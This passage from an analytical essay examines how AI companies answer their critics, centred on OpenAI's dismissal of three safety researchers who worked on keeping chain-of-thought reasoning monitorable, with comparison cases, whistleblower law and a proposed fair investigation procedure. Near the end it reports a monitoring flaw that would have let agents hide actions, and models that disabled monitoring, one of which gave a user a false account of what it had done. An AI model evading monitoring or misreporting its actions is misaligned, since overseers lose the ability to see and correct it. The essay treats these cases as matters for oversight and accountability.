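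| Does it say what it checked? | No; they list earlier safety work | No; he cites recent events in the industry, not a review of Anthropic's conduct |
| Does it concede what is true? | Only in general terms, mostly in Altman's post the day before | Yes, that the danger is serious and progress is too fast |
| Does it give reasons for rejecting the rest? | A few, about learning from deployment | Yes, mainly that stopping would let authoritarian states get ahead |
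| Does it set a date for further findings? | No | No; he promised evaluators but no date for a first report |

Amodei did better, though he also had an easier task. Coxon's complaints were mostly about the whole industry, so Amodei could agree with them without admitting that Anthropic had broken a promise. Leike's complaint about computing power called for a number. OpenAI could have written something like this, with the figure filled in:

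> Jan Leike says his team struggled to get computing power. In July 2023 we promised the team 20% of the computing power we had secured by then, spread over four years. We checked our records, and in the first ten months the team received [X]% of the promised amount. That is behind schedule, and he is right to complain. We don't agree that products come before safety here, and we explain why below. A director who had no part in these decisions will review the requests that managers refused, and we will publish her findings by 30 June.

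The company made the promise as a percentage of its computing power, so it could report on it the same way without disclosing the total, which it might say is a trade secret.

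## When the critic is accused of misconduct

When a company dismisses a critic for breaking its rules, privacy and the risk of a defamation suit discourage it from giving details publicly. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the offence was real or an excuse to dismiss the critic. OpenAI has been in this position with three of its safety researchers since October 2026.

### What the three researchers did

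Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had all worked on keeping AI models' reasoning readable. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read these steps to catch misbehaviour, as OpenAI's researchers did when they reconstructed the Hugging Face break-in. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper urging companies to preserve this ability, and Wang was a co-author. A model designed to do more of its reasoning without writing it down might be more capable but much harder to monitor.

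*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter published by Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, describes their jobs at the company. Korbak studied why the reasoning of models like Astra had become harder to monitor, and was the technical contact for METR during its inquiry into the break-in. Balesni tested models for misalignment and worked on the break-in. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

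They criticised the company openly while they worked there. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a post in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, and another in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI had therefore tolerated their blunt criticism for some time. This supports its claim that it didn't dismiss them for criticism, but only fairly weakly, because managers can run out of patience.

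### The leak inquiry

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

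METR had meanwhile contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs from the break-in. Korbak talked with him through OpenAI's internal chat and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its security team called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates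 the dismissals to 1 October.

OpenAI had good reasons to investigate. A new model design may be among the most valuable secrets an AI company has, and even Anthropic, which promised METR employee-like access in October, told its staff not to share model architectures. OpenAI also had reason to fear spies, because police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms, according to the Free Press Journal.

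Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, though. Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If 50% of innocent staff and 80% of leakers used them, finding them would raise a 10% probability that someone was a leaker to only about 15%. OpenAI could make a better argument that staff shouldn't use them for work at all, because a company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant records, and Korbak was discussing an incident that regulators and courts were likely to examine. OpenAI doesn't appear to have made this argument publicly. Its spokeswoman said only that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, and that this was not the sole reason for the dismissals.

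### Three accusations and three answers

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. In the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprinted, he said the only reason he got was the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Nobody told him what he had said or when, or put anything in writing.

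Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that it suspected him of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any. According to the letter, he checked with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. IT didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake and, by her account, told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

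Her account is the easiest to check because the IT request, the mailbox logs and her message to the executive should all still exist. Her case has no obvious connection with METR. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim that the misconduct went beyond contact with evaluators, but also with the possibility that the company was looking for something to hold against each of three employees it found troublesome.

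OpenAI's research leaders defended the dismissals in an internal memo on 7 October and a public note on 9 October. In the note, which Financial Express printed in full, they said the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and promised that the company would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If Wang's account is complete, she made a good-faith mistake, so either OpenAI believes she did something more or it was much less forgiving than it says.

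*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but didn't link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. But according to KJZZ, the company told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator. This suggests that the work was part of the case against them.

The letter also mentions a rumour among staff that someone had shared a board-level memo. The three say OpenAI never raised the memo with them. If OpenAI dismissed them over the memo, it did so without letting them respond. If it didn't, it could have told its staff so without revealing anything confidential.

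### The letter's requests and the reported fear

The three made fairly modest requests. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. They also wanted written rules for working with outside safety organisations that made clear what was allowed.

OpenAI said it agreed with them. Mowshowitz pointed out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the statement is weak evidence. Clear rules would be better evidence. In November OpenAI published protocols for working with the four evaluators it had chosen, but an employee who wants to discuss a safety idea with another outside researcher may still be unsure what she is allowed to do.

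Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The claim is plausible, since people who don't know why their colleagues lost their jobs will avoid anything that resembles what those colleagues did. But it comes second-hand from someone with a stake in the dispute, and no survey supports it. Mowshowitz noted that current OpenAI staff had said nothing publicly about the dismissals, which could reflect fear or simply respect for a private employment matter.

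### What has happened since

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but that hasn't happened. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, later hired Greenblatt, and was among the evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. OpenAI probably wouldn't have signed if it had strong evidence that Greenblatt had leaked its secrets, though suspicion of him may be one reason the terms are narrow. METR had asked to examine internal incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, but Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI limited the first assessment to misbehaviour in one large training run. All three researchers see the agreements as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access.

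An earlier pilot shows that close contact can help evaluators find flaws. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards. It received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. Limits like these make evaluators depend more on candid staff. Wang worries that staff will now be too afraid to tell evaluators what is happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

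On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they gave the company until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply. The lawmakers couldn't compel one while their party was in the minority, but from January a committee with a Democratic majority could issue a subpoena.

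California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the problem openly and that every major AI company had encountered it. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) describes claims about the attack, not the dismissals. The case could still bring out internal messages about what safety staff warned of and how managers reacted.

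None of the three appears to have sued, and nobody appears to have published an independent review of the dismissals. The main disputes are therefore still open:

| Question | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they give confidential information to outsiders? | They mishandled sensitive information and broke clear policies | They never shared confidential information outside the company | The documents and surviving messages |
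| Was using Signal an offence? | It wasn't approved, but wasn't the only reason | Disappearing messages are normal security practice | The written rule, and how OpenAI treated other users |
| What did Wang do wrong? | The access itself was not the problem | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | Mailbox logs and the IT request |
| Did they get a chance to answer? | The investigation was thorough | They got no written explanation, and nobody asked them about the board-level memo | Notes of the interviews and exit meetings |
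| Did their criticism contribute? | No | Korbak believes it did | The decision-makers' messages and earlier penalties |

Even Balesni isn't certain about the motive. After the Wall Street Journal's report, he wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

### Timnit Gebru at Google

In November 2020 a Google manager told Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. The paper discussed the models' energy use and the biases they learn from training data. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, complaining about her treatment and urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they changed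 nothing.

Google told Timnit Gebru that it accepted her resignation immediately, and that parts of her email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, said that she had submitted the paper for review one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that the paper omitted recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Her colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice.

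An employer can reasonably take an ultimatum as an offer to resign, but Gebru had offered to agree on a departure date, and Google chose one for her. Its complaint about the email also makes the departure look more like discipline than an accepted resignation. The two-week rule may have been real, but if Google seldom enforced it, breaking it doesn't explain why Google treated this paper differently.

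Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had made some staff doubt their place at the company and promised a review. In February 2021 Google changed some of its departure procedures but didn't publish the review's findings. That month it also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethical AI team with Gebru. Mitchell had used a script to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, and Google accused her of moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. A critic can have a fair complaint and still break a legitimate rule while collecting evidence for it.

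### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

The blog post *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* relays the account Leopold Aschenbrenner gave on a podcast two months after his dismissal in April 2024. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and after a security incident he shared it with some board members. He said the company gave him a warning over this.

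OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking. By his account, the leak was a brainstorming document about safety he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him the security memo was a major reason it had dismissed him instead of warning him again.

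OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. It said it had dealt with the security incident and told the board about it before he joined. That answers part of his criticism of OpenAI's security but doesn't explain why sending the document deserved dismissal. Outsiders can at least discuss whether the line in the document was confidential, because Aschenbrenner knew the charge and could describe it.

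### Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI

Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, opposed OpenAI's plan to allow sexual content for adults in ChatGPT. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* reports that the company dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, and said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

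The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Her objection to the product isn't evidence of whether she discriminated against a colleague. An employer can't ignore a discrimination complaint just because the accused is a critic, since the person who made it is entitled to a fair hearing too. It would be useful to compare her case with similar complaints against executives who supported the launch.

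### The order of proof

Courts have a standard way to handle cases where an employer may have had both a good and a bad reason for its action. California's SB 53 divides the question into two stages.

The employee must first show that her protected disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the punishment, though not necessarily the only or main one. She must show this "by a preponderance of the evidence", meaning that it is more likely than not. If she succeeds, the developer must show "by clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for "legitimate, independent reasons" even if she had never made the disclosure. California judges explain this standard to juries as "highly probable", so the developer fails to meet it if jurors think there is a 60% chance that it would have dismissed her anyway.

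The state's general whistleblower law uses the same test, and one case shows why it matters. Wallen Lawson, a sales manager at the paint company PPG, reported that his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong colour, so that the shop would sell it at a deep discount and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. A federal judge ruled against him because he hadn't shown that this reason was a pretext. In 2022 the California Supreme Court held that he didn't need to, since an employer can have a genuine reason and still be retaliating.

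Aschenbrenner's account would fit this test well, although SB 53 didn't exist in 2024 and a court might not have treated his memo as a protected disclosure. If OpenAI really told him that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned, it was a contributing factor. OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have fired him for the brainstorming document alone.

The first stage would be harder for the three researchers. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to METR or Greenblatt, so OpenAI could lawfully punish unauthorised contact with them as long as protected reports played no part. The three would have to rely on what they told managers and others with authority over the problem. OpenAI could still argue that a proposal for industry-wide limits on model design is a policy argument and doesn't report the "specific and substantial danger" that SB 53 requires. If the researchers got past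 this stage, OpenAI would have to produce the details it has so far kept private.

### Comparing critics with everyone else

The best way to find out what a company would have done anyway is to look at how it treated other people. In an invented case, 40 employees shared similar material with outsiders last year. Ten of them were critics of the company's safety decisions. The company dismissed three of the 40, and all three were critics. If it had chosen three people at random, the chance of this would have been:

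10/40 × 9/39 × 8/38 ≈ 1.2%

Chance alone is a poor explanation, which leaves retaliation and several others. The 1.2% figure is not the probability that the company is innocent.

The critics may have behaved differently from their colleagues. Suppose only eight of the 40 employees used disappearing messages, and six of those eight were critics. If the company dismissed three of the eight without regard to their opinions, there would be a 36% chance that all three were critics. This is the right comparison only if the company treated disappearing messages as serious before it found them on critics' phones.

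The company may also have searched unevenly. Suppose it checked 12 phones, ten of them belonging to critics, and dismissed three of the 12 owners at random. All three would be critics 55% of the time. The penalties would look fair, but the company would still have to explain why it checked every critic's phone and only two of the other 30. It might have a good answer, since an inquiry naturally starts with the people who worked on the leaked subject, and at OpenAI the people who worked on monitoring were also the ones most worried about losing it.

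The calculation also treats the three dismissals as separate choices. If investigators found all three people through their chats with the same outsider, the cases are closer to one event than three. Whoever makes the comparison should decide who counts as a critic and what counts as similar material before looking at who lost their job, because afterwards it is easy to find criticism in anyone's messages.

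Outsiders can't do this calculation for OpenAI. They know it dismissed three critics, but not how many other people used Signal with outside researchers or what happened to them. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed the pacing petition, so signing alone wasn't enough to get someone dismissed.

### A fair investigation

A company could protect both its secrets and its critics with a procedure like this:

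1. It writes its rules down before it enforces them, including which channels staff may use with outside evaluators and who can approve an exception. If staff commonly ignore a rule, it warns everyone before punishing anyone.
2. A board committee appoints an investigator from outside the team that the employee has criticised. Nobody whose decisions she has criticised chooses the penalty.
3. The investigator gives her the charge in writing, with the rule, the date and the document or message concerned.
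4. She has at least five working days to answer, with access to her own messages and help from a lawyer or colleague. The company can suspend her access to secrets in the meantime, but continues to pay her.
5. Before deciding on a penalty, someone who doesn't know her name or her opinions compares the case with earlier ones.
6. She receives the decision and its reasons in writing, and can appeal to a person who took no part in it.
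7. Someone else reviews her safety concern, whether or not she broke a rule.

Companies may object that making specific charges would reveal how they catch leakers. They can usually withhold the method and still show the employee the document she is accused of leaking, which she has presumably already seen. A witness who fears reprisals can stay anonymous if other evidence supports the charge, but the company shouldn't dismiss an employee solely on the word of someone she can't question.

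A more serious objection is that a real leaker could do more damage in five days. Suspending her access removes most of that risk, and dismissing her the same day can't recover a secret she has already given away.

Her answer can also save the company from a mistake. An investigator might never look for evidence like the IT request Wang describes unless the accused person mentions it.

An employee who expects to lose her job if she refuses a search of her personal phone can't freely consent to it, and the phone may contain messages to her doctor, her lawyer or the attorney general. If the company learns from the search that she has contacted the attorney general, it will be harder for the company to prove later that this didn't influence its decision. An outside examiner should therefore search only for messages with named contacts between set dates, and give the company only those relevant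 to the charge.

Comparing a case with earlier ones requires records that many companies don't keep. A simple register listing the rule broken, the sensitivity of the material, the person's seniority and the penalty would be enough to start with. If the company has previously given warnings for similar conduct, it should explain why this case deserves dismissal. Seniority can be a legitimate reason, since a senior person should know the rules better, but the company must then hold senior people who support its decisions to the same standard.

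An institution should review the safety concern without waiting for the disciplinary case, and it may need a panel for a hard technical question. At OpenAI, who used Signal has no bearing on whether new designs make models harder to monitor. The Hans India reported that the company had disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one of them, GPT-6 Astra reportedly gave the user a false account of what it had done. A reviewer should interview Korbak, Balesni and Wang about such cases even if the charges against them are true, because they may know which logs to read.
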